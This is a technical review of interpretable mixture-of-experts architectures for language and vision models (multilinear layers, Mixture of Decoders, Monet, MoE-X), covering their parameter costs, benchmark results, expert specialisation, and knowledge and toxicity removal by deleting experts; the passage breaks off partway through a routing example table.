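In language, the multilinear models did slightly worse, with losses 0.010 and 0.017 higher (perplexities of 17.9 and 18.0 instead of 17.7). In vision, they did better by about one percentage point. A two-level version of the Mixer, with 128 experts per layer, scored 71.24% with CP and 71.56% with the tensor ring.

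The language result comes from one random seed per design. Ternovtsii and Bilak's repeated runs of a small language model on different data differed by up to 0.013. The gap in GPT-2 could be mostly noise, or a small real loss in performance that would grow or shrink with model size. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues claim comparable accuracy only for models of around 100 million parameters.

A dense model is also a weaker baseline than a standard mixture of experts. PEER and standard mixtures outperform dense models at equal training compute because they store extra weights. The multilinear layer lacks these extra weights, so a developer with memory to spare would probably lose more performance by choosing it over a standard mixture than the table suggests. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues compared it with other mixtures only as the final layer of a vision model, where it did well.

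The clear strength of multilinear mixtures of experts is their low memory use. By the paper's count, GPT-2 with 256 conventional experts per layer would need 14.5 billion feedforward parameters, compared with 57 million in the multilinear versions. In a test of one layer with 128 experts, peak memory was 14 MB for the CP version and 16 MB for the tensor-ring version, compared with 12 MB for an ordinary linear layer and 765 MB for a sparse mixture of experts.

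An equal operation count does not guarantee equal speed, and the factorised layers were much slower than the linear layer on a single input. The linear layer took 0.01 milliseconds, the tensor ring 0.94 and CP 1.05, although all three had the same number of parameters. The sparse mixture took 0.80. The factorised layers split the work into several small steps, and the fixed overhead of each step probably dominates when there is only one input. The gap should be much smaller on the large batches used in training.

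### Evidence that the experts specialise

Most of the evidence for specialisation comes from a different setting. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues took CLIP and DINO, two vision models that others had already trained, added a single multilinear layer at or near the output, and fine-tuned them to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They then set one expert's weights to zero at a time and recorded the fraction of its accuracy that each class lost. An ideal expert would take away all the accuracy on one class and none on the others. Their polysemanticity score for expert n is the distance between the measured losses d^(n) and that ideal:

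$$p^{(n)} = \left\lVert d^{(n)} - \mathbb{1}^{(n)} \right\rVert_2$$

where 𝟙^(n) has a one at the class that lost most and zeros elsewhere. The average score fell steadily as they raised the number of experts from 32 to 1,024, in both models. In the versions with many experts, entmax also gave lower scores than softmax.

The score is 1 both for an expert whose removal wipes out two whole classes and for one whose removal changes almost nothing. A falling average can therefore mean that experts serve fewer classes, that each has become more necessary to its class, or both. The results for individual experts suggest both, since removing one did more damage to fewer classes when the layer had more experts. The test shows that the experts affect the model's answers, which looking at the images that activate them could not show. But it covers only ImageNet's classes, so an expert for a texture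 or a background would look polysemantic.

They also used the experts to edit a model. A CLIP model with 128 experts in its final layer judged age correctly for only 56% of photographs of older women. They found which experts were active on these photographs and adjusted the output in proportion to those experts' activity. This raised accuracy for older women to 87% but lowered overall accuracy from 89.0% to 84.7%. Shifting the output by the same amount for every photograph was slightly worse, with 84% accuracy for older women and 83.4% overall. For hair colour in blond men, both methods reached about 84 to 85% accuracy, but editing through the experts lowered overall accuracy by 1 point, while the uniform shift lowered it by 3.4.

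There is less evidence from language models. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues generated a million short texts with the multilinear GPT-2 and looked for the tokens on which each expert had the most weight. In the fifth layer, one expert favoured compound adjectives and another favoured equality and comparison operators, but other experts mixed unrelated themes. In a larger model with 2,048 experts per layer, the researchers could activate a chosen expert to steer the text towards the weather, police violence, programming or foreign politics. They picked these four experts by hand, and report that many others had no clear effect. The language models therefore have a measured loss in performance but no measured gain in monosemanticity. The vision models that show the gain are mostly existing networks with one new layer.

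### Mixture of Decoders

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) applies factorised experts to an existing language model. It aims to replace one of the model's feedforward layers with a layer of tens of thousands of experts while changing the model's predictions as little as possible.

The usual tool for this purpose is a transcoder, a very wide feedforward layer with only K neurons active per token. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it learns to map the original layer's input to its output. The transcoder's own output is a weighted sum of K fixed vectors, and Oldfield, Im and colleagues argue that sums of so few vectors are too restrictive to copy a dense layer well.

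Mixture of Decoders makes whole matrices sparse instead of neurons. It first computes a hidden vector z of H numbers, as many as in the original layer, and leaves it dense. Its router picks the top K of N experts. Each expert is a matrix from the hidden vector to the output:

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\, W_n^\top z, \qquad W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$$

All the experts share the matrix D, and expert n adds only a vector c_n, which rescales each of the O outputs. Because the rescaling does not depend on z, the sum splits into two factors:

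$$y = (C^\top a) * (D^\top z)$$

The rows of C are the experts' vectors, and * multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose the shared part D^⊤z is (4, −2, 1), and two experts with vectors (1, 0.5, 2) and (0, 3, 1) are active with weights 1 and 0.5. The weighted sum of the experts' vectors is (1, 2, 2.5), and multiplying the shared part by it entry by entry gives the output (4, −4, 2.5).

The experts' matrices use O(N + H) weights instead of NHO. At the size used for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, separate matrices for the same number of experts would need 2.16 trillion weights. Multiplying D by a diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal doesn't change its rank, so every expert can have as high a rank as the original layer's output matrix. The measured ranks were about 99% of the maximum. This design avoids the multilinear layer's limit on rank, but every expert is still the same matrix with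 its output columns rescaled.

### How faithfully it copies the original layer

Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested the design in four language models. They froze each model and trained replacements for one feedforward layer to reproduce its output, using 480 million tokens. Transcoders and Mixtures of Decoders had nearly the same total number of parameters. The last column below is calculated from the original models' dimensions.

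| Base model | Experts, Mixture of Decoders | Neurons, transcoder | Weights in either replacement | Weights in the original layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 21,490 | 24,576 | 37.7M | 4.7M |
| Pythia-410M | 28,658 | 32,768 | 67.1M | 8.4M |
| Pythia-1.4B | 57,330 | 65,536 | 268M | 33.6M |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86,015 | 98,304 | 604M | 75.5M |

They then put each replacement into its model and measured the next-token loss at five levels of sparsity. Mixture of Decoders had a lower loss than the transcoder at every level in all four models. It also beat the skip transcoder, a variant with slightly more parameters that adds a direct linear path from input to output. The loss with Mixture of Decoders hardly depended on K, so its lead was widest when few units were active, which is where researchers usually expect the clearest features. At the smallest K, its reconstruction error was as little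 as a tenth of the transcoder's. Another 48 replacements, for other layers of the same models, gave the same ranking when K was small. The losses are plotted as curves without printed values, so they show the ranking but not the exact increase in loss at each K.

The effect also shows in generated text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues gave the models the first four words of 512 web texts and compared the next 32 tokens with those of the unaltered model. Mixture of Decoders preserved the original wording far more often than the transcoders did. Of the eight openings they print for Pythia-410M, Mixture of Decoders kept seven unchanged and the transcoder kept three.

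In these experiments, the drop in performance reflects how imperfectly the replacement layer copies the original layer of an existing model. A perfect copy would leave the model's loss unchanged. When a model is instead trained from scratch with an unusual layer, its other layers can adapt to it, and the whole network can settle on a different solution that predicts equally well.

A design that copies a trained layer poorly can still add little loss when a model is trained with it. When Oldfield, Im and colleagues used a CP multilinear layer as the replacement, with 32 active experts and the total parameters fixed, it copied the original well near full rank but clearly worse at lower ranks. Yet low-rank layers throughout GPT-2 had raised the loss by no more than 0.017 when the model trained with them from the start. We therefore can't use a copying score to predict how well a model would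 perform if it trained with Mixture of Decoders layers from the start, and a poor score would not rule the design out.

The comparison with the original layer also doesn't hold size or computation equal. Each replacement has eight times as many weights as the original layer and needs more computation, because the router scores every expert. In GPT-2, the expert layer needs about 21 million multiplications per token, compared with 4.7 million in the original layer and 19 million in the transcoder. Replacing all twelve feedforward layers would increase the model from 124 million parameters to about 520 million. Even if the replacements reproduced the original layers perfectly, the model would use much more memory and run much more slowly.

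### How much the experts explain

High fidelity is only useful for interpretability if the experts account for it, and the dense hidden vector gives some reason to doubt that they do. If the router gave one expert the same weight on every token, and that expert left all the outputs unscaled, the rest of the layer could copy the original exactly without the other experts. The trained layers did tend to develop a shared expert that was active on every token. Fidelity also depended heavily on the dense part. In Llama-3.2-3B, the error was almost ten times lower when the replacement computed its hidden vector with the same kind of gated unit as the original layer.

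Oldfield, Im and colleagues found that varying K at random during training largely prevented the shared expert, with little increase in error. A single expert is then less likely to account for the whole adjustment. But the experts still rescale the output of a dense, polysemantic computation, so a researcher who knows which experts were active can tell how the layer adjusted that output but not how it was computed. A transcoder is less faithful, but its K active neurons account for all of its output except a constant.

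The direct tests of interpretability used layers with 32 active units. One group measured whether any single expert could recognise a known property of a text: its topic, sentiment, language or programming language, or the profession of the person it describes. On 24 such tasks, the best expert did about as well as the best neuron in a transcoder. On ten harder tasks about individual people, such as inferring an occupation from a surname, Mixture of Decoders was slightly worse on average. Each result comes from the best of tens of thousands of units, so these tests show that some experts match familiar concepts but provide little evidence about a typical expert.

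In a steering test that also covered ordinary experts, Oldfield, Im and colleagues amplified each of the first 100 experts in turn and had the model complete the phrase "Let's talk about" ten times. Two other language models rated how far the ten completions shared a theme and how fluent they were. Mixture of Decoders and the transcoders showed a similar trade-off between the two ratings. On this evidence, Mixture of Decoders improves fidelity without making individual units noticeably easier or harder to interpret than a transcoder's. The tests do not cover the hidden vector, which the transcoder doesn't have.

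### A stronger baseline than the transcoder

Later work suggests that a pruned version of the original layer can be a harder baseline to beat on fidelity than a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active of a layer's original neurons, about 50 per token, and trained a linear map to correct the result. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, this changed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, even though its reconstruction error was much higher. A tenfold reduction in reconstruction error therefore need not bring a similar improvement in prediction. This concern applies only partly to the comparison between Mixture of Decoders and transcoders, because Oldfield, Im and colleagues also measured next-token loss. However, they did not test a pruned and corrected version of the original layer.

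Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons in the original model. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features made up more than half of all feature activations. The original neurons were about as monosemantic as transcoder features at strong activations, but less so across the full range. Transcoders were much better at isolating narrow concepts. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

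The cross-layer transcoder, a newer design that *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) develops further, finds sparse features at every layer, and each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. It imitates all of a model's feedforward layers together, whereas Oldfield, Im and colleagues trained each replacement to copy a single layer. If every layer were replaced with such a copy, each copy's small errors would feed into the next, so single-layer results may understate how much fidelity a fully converted model loses.

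## Monet: 262,144 experts per layer against dense models of similar size

Monet, short for Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers, replaces each feedforward layer with 262,144 experts. Park and colleagues (ICLR 2025) trained Monet models from scratch at three sizes, up to 4.1 billion parameters, and trained dense models of similar size on the same amount of text from the same source. Their comparison therefore covers models with experts in every layer at a useful scale, whereas He's PEER experiments replaced only one layer and the multilinear GPT-2 had 124 million parameters.

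### Experts made from halves

A Monet expert is a small feedforward network with m hidden neurons (16 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model). A bottom matrix turns the input into m activations, and a top matrix turns those into an output. Monet keeps 512 bottom matrices and 512 top matrices in separate lists, and every pairing of one from each list counts as an expert. Leaving out the bias terms, expert (i, j) computes

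$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

where U_i is a bottom matrix, V_j is a top matrix, and σ is ReLU followed by squaring. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairings. PEER builds its experts' addresses this way but stores each expert's weights separately. Monet builds the weights this way too.

At a width of 2,048, each half holds 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, so the 1,024 halves hold 33.6 million. Storing 262,144 complete experts would take 17.2 billion weights per layer. Doubling the length of both lists would double the weights and quadruple the number of experts.

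A conventional dense layer of this width, with 8,192 hidden neurons, also has 33.6 million weights, and the counts match exactly at all three model sizes. Monet therefore builds its experts from the same number of weights as a dense layer, without the extra stored parameters that seem to explain most of PEER's advantage. Its experts are also less independent than PEER's, because each one shares one of its two halves with each of 1,022 others.

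### Reordering the sums

Running 262,144 experts one by one on every token would be far too slow. Monet avoids this because an expert's weight is a product. If the router gives bottom half i the weight a_i and top half j the weight b_j, expert (i, j) gets a_i b_j, and the sum over all pairings separates:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i b_j\,V_j\,\sigma(U_i x) = \sum_{j} b_j V_j\left(\sum_{i} a_i\,\sigma(U_i x)\right)$$

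The right-hand side runs each bottom half once, mixes the results into one vector of m numbers, and runs each top half once on that vector. The layer therefore computes 1,024 small matrix products instead of running 262,144 experts separately.

In a small example, two bottom halves have one neuron each, with activations of 2 and 6, and each half has a weight of 0.5. The top halves are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The four experts return (2, 0), (0, 4), (6, 0) and (0, 12), with weights of 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, so the output is (3, 2). The reordered version first mixes the bottom halves to get 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. The top halves then give 0.75 × 4 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) and 0.25 × 4 × (0, 2) = (0, 2), which add up to the same output.

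Monet runs several routing heads in parallel, eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Each head has its own weights, but all heads use the same halves:

$$y = \sum_{j} V_j \sum_{h} b_{hj} \sum_{i} a_{hi}\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

The inner sum reduces the bottom halves' output to 16 numbers per head, or 128 across all eight heads, while a dense layer of this width passes 8,192 numbers from its first matrix to its second. The top halves can still produce varied outputs because their weights change from token to token, but information missing from those 128 numbers can affect the output only through the router.

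### The vertical version

Park and colleagues call this design horizontal decomposition (HD), because it cuts each expert between its bottom and top layers. They also built a vertical version (VD), which gives each expert half of its neurons from part i and half from part j. If p_i and q_j are the activations of those two sets of neurons, the two halves of the expert's output are

$$\text{first half} = A_i\,p_i + B_i\,q_j, \qquad \text{second half} = C_j\,p_i + D_j\,q_j$$

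With 16 neurons per expert, parts i and j supply eight each. Part i also holds the weights from all 16 neurons to the first half of the output, and part j holds those to the second half. The layer stores as many expert weights as the HD version and requires equivalent computation.

The sum over pairings now splits into four blocks, one for each of the matrices A, B, C and D. The two blocks in which one part processes the other part's neurons go through the same kind of mixing as in HD. The other two do not. Since each head's weights b_hj add up to one, the block with A simplifies to

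$$\sum_{i}\left(\sum_{h} a_{hi}\right) A_i\,p_i$$

In VD, every active part sends its neurons' values directly to the output through its own weights, without first compressing them into a few shared numbers. This may explain why VD had a higher average score than HD in every comparison.

### Routing and its two extra losses

Monet scores the two lists of halves much as PEER scores its half-keys, but it skips PEER's last step, choosing the best pairings, and uses every pairing of an active bottom half with an active top half. If a head activates bottom halves 3 and 7 and top halves 2 and 9, it activates four experts, because it can't run experts (3, 2) and (7, 9) without also running (3, 9) and (7, 2). Some experts will therefore be active on a token only because each of their halves belongs to another useful pairing, which makes it harder to infer an expert's meaning from the tokens that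 activate it.

Sorting the scores to find the highest ones is slow on the chips that train these models. Park and colleagues instead use batch normalisation, which tracks the mean and spread of the scores over a batch of tokens. The layer can use these statistics to estimate how high a score must be to rank near the top. After training, the model keeps using the statistics it gathered. Park and colleagues say this shortens training without hurting performance, but they don't say how much time it saves.

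Two extra losses shape the routing. The uniformity loss penalises a router that overuses some halves and neglects others. For one head and one list it is

$$L_{\text{unif}} = -\frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512}\log a_i$$

where a_i is the share of routing weight that half i receives. The loss is lowest, at ln 512 ≈ 6.238, when all shares are equal. The ambiguity loss is one minus the largest weight that a head gives to any half for a token, so it falls as the router commits to a single choice. Training multiplies both losses by a small number λ and adds them to the prediction loss. Together they push the router to use all the halves across a text but only a few for any one token.

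The ambiguity loss is partly meant to make experts easier to interpret, so it could plausibly reduce accuracy. Park and colleagues tested this by training the 1.4-billion-parameter model with different values of λ. The last column is the average score on the eight benchmarks described below.

| λ | Uniformity loss | Ambiguity loss | Five-shot average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.433 | 0.611 | 0.505 |
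| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 (chosen) | 6.280 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.260 | 0.502 |

Without the extra losses, a head gave its highest-weighted half about 39% of the weight on average. This rose to 50% at the chosen setting and 74% at the strongest. The benchmark scores moved by less than a point, which could easily be noise between training runs. More decisive routing therefore seems to do little harm to performance. It also can't explain why Monet trails the dense model, because even without the extra losses Monet scored only 0.505, compared with 0.518 for the dense model.

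Even at the chosen setting, a token relies on more than one expert. If a head gives one bottom half 50% of the bottom weight and one top half 50% of the top weight, the expert that combines them gets only 25% of the total.

### What the comparison holds equal

Park and colleagues trained all the models in the main comparison on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages and educational material, using the same learning rate and batch size. They also counted operations for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and tried a version with a separate router in each layer.

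| Model | Total parameters | Operations to process 2 million tokens | Five-shot average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.345B | 6,226 trillion | 0.518 |
| Monet, one router per four layers | 1.465B | 6,745 trillion | 0.510 |
| Monet, one router per layer | 1.767B | 8,018 trillion | 0.511 |

The standard version of Monet, in the second row, has 9% more parameters than the dense model and needs 8% more operations. Because both models were trained on the same amount of text, Monet also used about 8% more training compute. At the other two sizes, it has about 10% and 8% more parameters. Monet and the dense models are thus nearly matched in total parameters and training compute, with a small advantage for Monet in both.

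Monet's active parameters nearly equal its total parameters, although only a few experts contribute strongly to each token. In the code that Park and colleagues published, the layer multiplies every token by all 1,024 expert halves, and the routing weights then cancel the parts that aren't relevant to that token. The standard Monet and the dense model both use about 2.3 operations per stored parameter for each token, so Monet's sparse routing saves no computation when the model runs.

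Monet's reordered sums are large, regular matrix products, which suit the hardware better than PEER's scattered lookups. Comparing Monet's speed with the dense model's would require measured times.

Most of Monet's extra parameters are in its routers. Judging by the difference between the two Monet versions, one router has about 16.8 million weights, half as many as all the experts in a layer combined. Park and colleagues therefore let four consecutive layers share one router, which leaves six routers in the 24-layer model. Based on the scores, sharing does not seem to hurt performance.

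However, sharing means that "expert 147,040 in group 5" refers to four experts, one in each of four consecutive layers, that are always active together and with the same weight. A researcher who labels it based on the tokens that activate it gives one label to four different computations.

### The benchmark results

The eight benchmarks are all multiple-choice. MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA contain exam-style questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande, PIQA, SIQA and CommonsenseQA test everyday reasoning. Five-shot prompts include five solved examples before each question, and zero-shot prompts include none. The table gives the average score over all eight benchmarks.

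| Dense model | Monet model | Setting | Dense | Monet-VD | Monet-HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M | 850M | zero-shot | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| 1.3B | 1.4B | zero-shot | 0.484 | 0.478 | 0.463 |
| 3.8B | 4.1B | zero-shot | 0.520 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| 770M | 850M | five-shot | 0.492 | 0.485 | 0.466 |
| 1.3B | 1.4B | five-shot | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 3.8B | 4.1B | five-shot | 0.567 | 0.550 | 0.535 |

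The dense model scores higher in every row despite having fewer parameters. Monet-VD trails it by 0.6 to 1.7 points (a point is 0.01), and Monet-HD by 1.7 to 3.2. These raw gaps understate the difference because guessing alone would average about 0.32. Counting only accuracy above guessing, Monet-VD scores about 4 to 7% lower than the dense model, and Monet-HD 8 to 15% lower.

The losses differ a good deal between benchmarks. The next table averages them over the three sizes and both settings.

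| Benchmark | Points lost by Monet-VD | Points lost by Monet-HD |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| ARC | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| SIQA | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| WinoGrande | 0.4 | 0.9 |

VD's most consistent loss was on HellaSwag, where it scored lower than the dense model in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. HellaSwag is closer to plain text prediction than the exam-style tests are, so Monet probably has a slightly higher perplexity too, although the benchmark table gives only accuracies. VD's largest single loss was 4.9 points, on CommonsenseQA at the largest model size with five examples.

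Some of the other differences are mostly noise. On OpenBookQA without examples, VD was 3 points behind the dense model at the smallest size and 2.6 points ahead at the middle one. But noise alone should put VD ahead about as often as behind, and VD scored higher in only 8 of the 48 comparisons, with two ties. A small real loss is the most likely explanation, although the comparisons are far from independent because they come from only three pairs of models.

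Park and colleagues describe Monet as having "competitive performance" with dense models with the same total number of parameters. This is fair for Monet-VD if it means a loss of about one point, but generous for Monet-HD. Monet-VD 1.4B still beat the dense 770M model by 1.5 points without examples in the prompt, and when they inserted sparse autoencoders into a finished model, its scores fell by much more than one point.

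They also point out that Monet's scores rise steadily with size. That shows the design can scale to 4 billion parameters, but not that the gap with dense models closes. With no examples in the prompt, VD's deficit was 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9 points from the smallest model to the largest. With five examples, it was 0.7, 0.8 and 1.7 points. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the 1.7-point deficit is the start of a trend.

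Park and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, and it may have suited one architecture better than the other. That could plausibly explain a gap of half a point, but it would be surprising if it also explained HD's 3-point deficit.

### The missing gain from extra parameters

Like the multilinear layer, Monet lacks the extra stored weights that help a standard mixture of experts beat a dense model. The benchmark table allows a rough estimate of the resulting performance loss because it includes OLMoE, an open standard mixture with 1.3 billion active parameters and 6.9 billion in total. After training on 100 billion tokens, OLMoE averaged 0.502 without examples. It beat the dense 1.3B model by 1.8 points and Monet-VD 1.4B by 2.4, with about as many active parameters as either. A developer who picks Monet over a standard mixture may therefore give up two or three points, compared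 with about one for picking it over a dense model.

That estimate is rough for two reasons. First, OLMoE trained on different text, which seems to have affected the scores. Nearly half of its lead over the dense 1.3B model comes from HellaSwag, where it was 6.7 points ahead, while on MMLU it was slightly behind. A model trained on educational pages should do relatively well on exam questions, so training OLMoE on FineWeb-Edu might have changed both gaps. Second, the OLMoE checkpoint comes from early in a run of 5 trillion tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves scores, so a run planned for 100 billion tokens might have done better.

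OLMoE also stores almost five times as many parameters as Monet 1.4B, so the comparison is of little use to someone short of memory. Monet-VD 4.1B scored 0.511, higher than OLMoE, with about 40% fewer stored parameters, but it used about three times as many on each token.

### Removing knowledge by domain

Monet loses accuracy, but it is designed so that researchers can identify and remove its experts. Park and colleagues tested this by deleting experts that seemed to specialise in one subject and checking whether the model got worse only at that subject.

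Park and colleagues grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into 14 domains. They counted an expert as a specialist if its routing probability in one domain was at least twice as high as in any other. By this rule, about 32% of the experts in Monet 1.4B were specialists. History had the most, with 118,407 across the six groups (7.5% of all experts). The average domain had 2.3%. They then removed one domain's specialists at a time.

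For comparison, they ran similar tests on a dense LLaMA model with 1.3 billion parameters and on OLMoE. The table averages the results over the 14 domains. "Loss elsewhere" is the average change in the 13 domains they didn't target.

| Model | Average accuracy before removal | Loss in the targeted domain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet 1.4B | 35.2% | 2.7 points | 0.2 points |
| OLMoE | 43.1% | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
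| Dense 1.3B | 35.5% | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

Removing a domain's specialists from Monet lowered accuracy in that domain about 15 times as much as in the others, compared with about twice as much in the other two models. Removing chemistry specialists, for example, lowered chemistry accuracy from 29.6% to 24.1% and accuracy in the other domains by an average of 0.3 points. This selectivity is the best evidence that Monet gains something useful in return for its accuracy loss.

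Monet also kept three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy after the removals. Guessing would score 25%, and Monet had started about 10 points above that per domain. In history, deleting 118,407 experts lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points. Results for single domains are also noisy. Engineering has 145 questions, so its 4.1-point drop amounts to six of them.

Park and colleagues tested the other two models somewhat differently. None of OLMoE's experts met the rule for a specialist, so they removed the expert that was most often the top choice in each domain. In the dense model, they suppressed an average of 6% of the neurons for each domain, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts. Removing a larger share is likely to cause more damage in other domains. A fairer test would remove units from each model until performance in the targeted domain had fallen by the same amount, then compare the losses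 in other domains.

The Monet paper also ran the test on Gemma 2 2B by suppressing features of sparse autoencoders. Scores in the targeted domains fell 4.2 points below the original model's, but inserting the autoencoders accounted for 3.9 of those points, so the suppression itself removed hardly any knowledge.

Park and colleagues conclude that a standard mixture-of-experts model has too few experts to avoid polysemanticity. This conclusion applies to whole experts, but not necessarily to the neurons inside them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that single neurons within such experts often identify a concept almost perfectly, while those in dense models do so less reliably.

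Removing experts from Monet may also slow it down. The reordered sum works only if every bottom half can pair with every top half. If some pairings are missing, the layer must mix the bottom halves separately for each top half. Doing this for all halves takes 8 × 512 × 512 × 16 = 33.6 million extra multiplications per token, about as many as the experts need in total. Skipping halves with zero weight could reduce that number.

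### Removing programming languages

The results were clearer for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained CodeMonet, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, on 100 billion tokens of code. They identified specialists with the same kind of rule and measured pass@100, the estimated share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests.

| Language removed | Share of experts removed | pass@100 before | pass@100 after | Average change in the other five |
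|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

Removing the experts associated with Python, Lua or PHP almost eliminated the model's ability in that language, with little damage to the others. JavaScript had the most experts removed, but the model kept more than two-thirds of its JavaScript score, so an expert's routing pattern is an imperfect guide to how much the model depends on it.

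A low score after removal may mean that the model has lost the tendency to continue in Python but kept much of what it knows about algorithms. Park and colleagues print three of CodeMonet's answers after they removed its Python experts. In one, the model continued a Python function with shell commands that start a web server. In another, asked for the length of a string, it wrote the main function of a C program. The near-intact scores in other languages also fit this reading. This would still be a success for interpretability, because it would mean that the Python experts hold little besides Python.

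This view would explain the difference from the MMLU results. A program's language shows in nearly every token, so a router can detect it easily. Knowledge of history covers many facts, and a question about one may activate experts for names, places or dates that other domains also use.

### Removing toxic text

Park and colleagues also looked for experts whose routing scores rose with the toxicity of the text. They removed those with a correlation above a threshold, then had Monet 1.4B continue 1,200 prompts that tend to produce toxic replies. A classifier scored 25 continuations of each prompt for toxicity, and they used the highest score for each prompt.

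Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered the average highest toxicity from 0.795 to 0.657, and the benchmark average stayed at 0.478. Removing 14.4% lowered toxicity to 0.552 and the benchmark average to 0.467. On a second set of prompts, about hate speech, removing 5.4% of the experts lowered the toxicity score from 0.642 to 0.504 and the benchmark average from 0.478 to 0.473.

A developer can remove a modest share of Monet's experts with almost no loss of accuracy, but removing toxicity thoroughly lowers accuracy about as much as switching from a dense model to Monet did. Most of the toxicity remains after the smaller removals. Removing 4.1% of the experts reduced the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 93% to 77%.

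### Whether single experts have clear meanings

The tests remove thousands of experts at a time. They show that experts for the same subject can be found and separated from the rest. They don't show that each expert is specific to that subject, because a group can be specific to biology even if each of its members responds to several unrelated things.

Park and colleagues describe single experts mainly through examples. One expert responds to the names of US states and another to chemical compounds. Two experts respond to the letters "Bay", one in phrases like "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", so they distinguish meanings and not just spellings.

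Other examples in the same paper fit their labels less well. An expert listed under biology is active on "species" and "extinction", but also on "tortoise", "tortured", "tortilla" and "couture", which share letters but not meaning. One listed under economics is active on "Obama" and on words that begin with "Ins", including "Insider", "Insuring" and "Inspector". Both experts look polysemantic, or specialised in spelling, but they carry subject labels because the rule depends only on how often an expert is active in each domain.

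Park and colleagues also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. They asked it for the meaning of a word, but replaced the word with the expert's average input. For an expert that responds to "cartilage", the answers included a protective membrane around organs and a flexible substance that supports tissue, which are close but not exact. They acknowledge that they only showed examples of this method and that how to measure the fit of such descriptions remains an open question. For the Monet language models, the loss of accuracy is well measured and there is good evidence of separable groups of experts, but there is no score for how monosemantic a typical expert is. Such scores exist only for much smaller Monet models that another group trained on chess.

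## MoE-X: routing tokens to the experts that activate most sparsely

MoE-X has eight experts per layer, each as large as the feedforward layer of an ordinary transformer, whereas Monet has 262,144. An expert that large will cover many concepts, so Yang and colleagues aim for monosemantic neurons rather than monosemantic experts. A layer in their smaller language model has 24,576 neurons, eight times as many as in a GPT-2 model of the same width, and at most a quarter of them can be active on any token.

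MoE-X differs from a standard mixture of experts in its activation function and its router. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function whose output is almost never exactly zero. MoE-X uses ReLU, so a neuron is off whenever its weighted input is negative. The router sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest neurons on.

Yang and colleagues also trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with the same number and size of experts, so we can estimate how much the changes hurt performance separately from the benefit of extra parameters.

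### From weights to routing scores

Suppose an expert has D neurons. Neuron n has a weight w_ni for each input number x_i, and its weighted input, or pre-activation, is

$$h_n = \sum_i w_{ni}\, x_i$$

The neuron is active if h_n is positive. Counting the active neurons exactly would require running the first half of every expert on every token, which would undo much of a mixture's computational saving, so Yang and colleagues estimate the count from summary statistics of the weights.

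They treat the D weights on input i as random draws from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². Each pre-activation is then a sum of normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean m and variance s²:

$$m = \sum_i \mu_i x_i, \qquad s^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$$

The probability that such a variable is positive is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is the same for every neuron in the expert, so the expected number of active neurons is

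$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) = \frac{D}{2}\left[1 + \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)\right]$$

The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1. All experts have the same D, so the one with the fewest expected active neurons has the highest value of −erf(m/√2s). The router uses this value as the expert's score, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights:

$$\omega = \mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\mathrm{TopK}\!\left(-\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{2}\,s_j}\right)\right)\right)$$

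For example, a router might choose two of three experts for the input (1, 2), where each expert has 3,072 neurons. In all three, the weights on the two input components have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2, so s² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and s = 0.5. The experts differ only in their mean weights.

| Expert | Mean weights | m | m/s | Expected active neurons | Score | Routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
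| A | −0.1, −0.2 | −0.5 | −1 | 487 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.2, −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1,536 | 0 | 0.34 |
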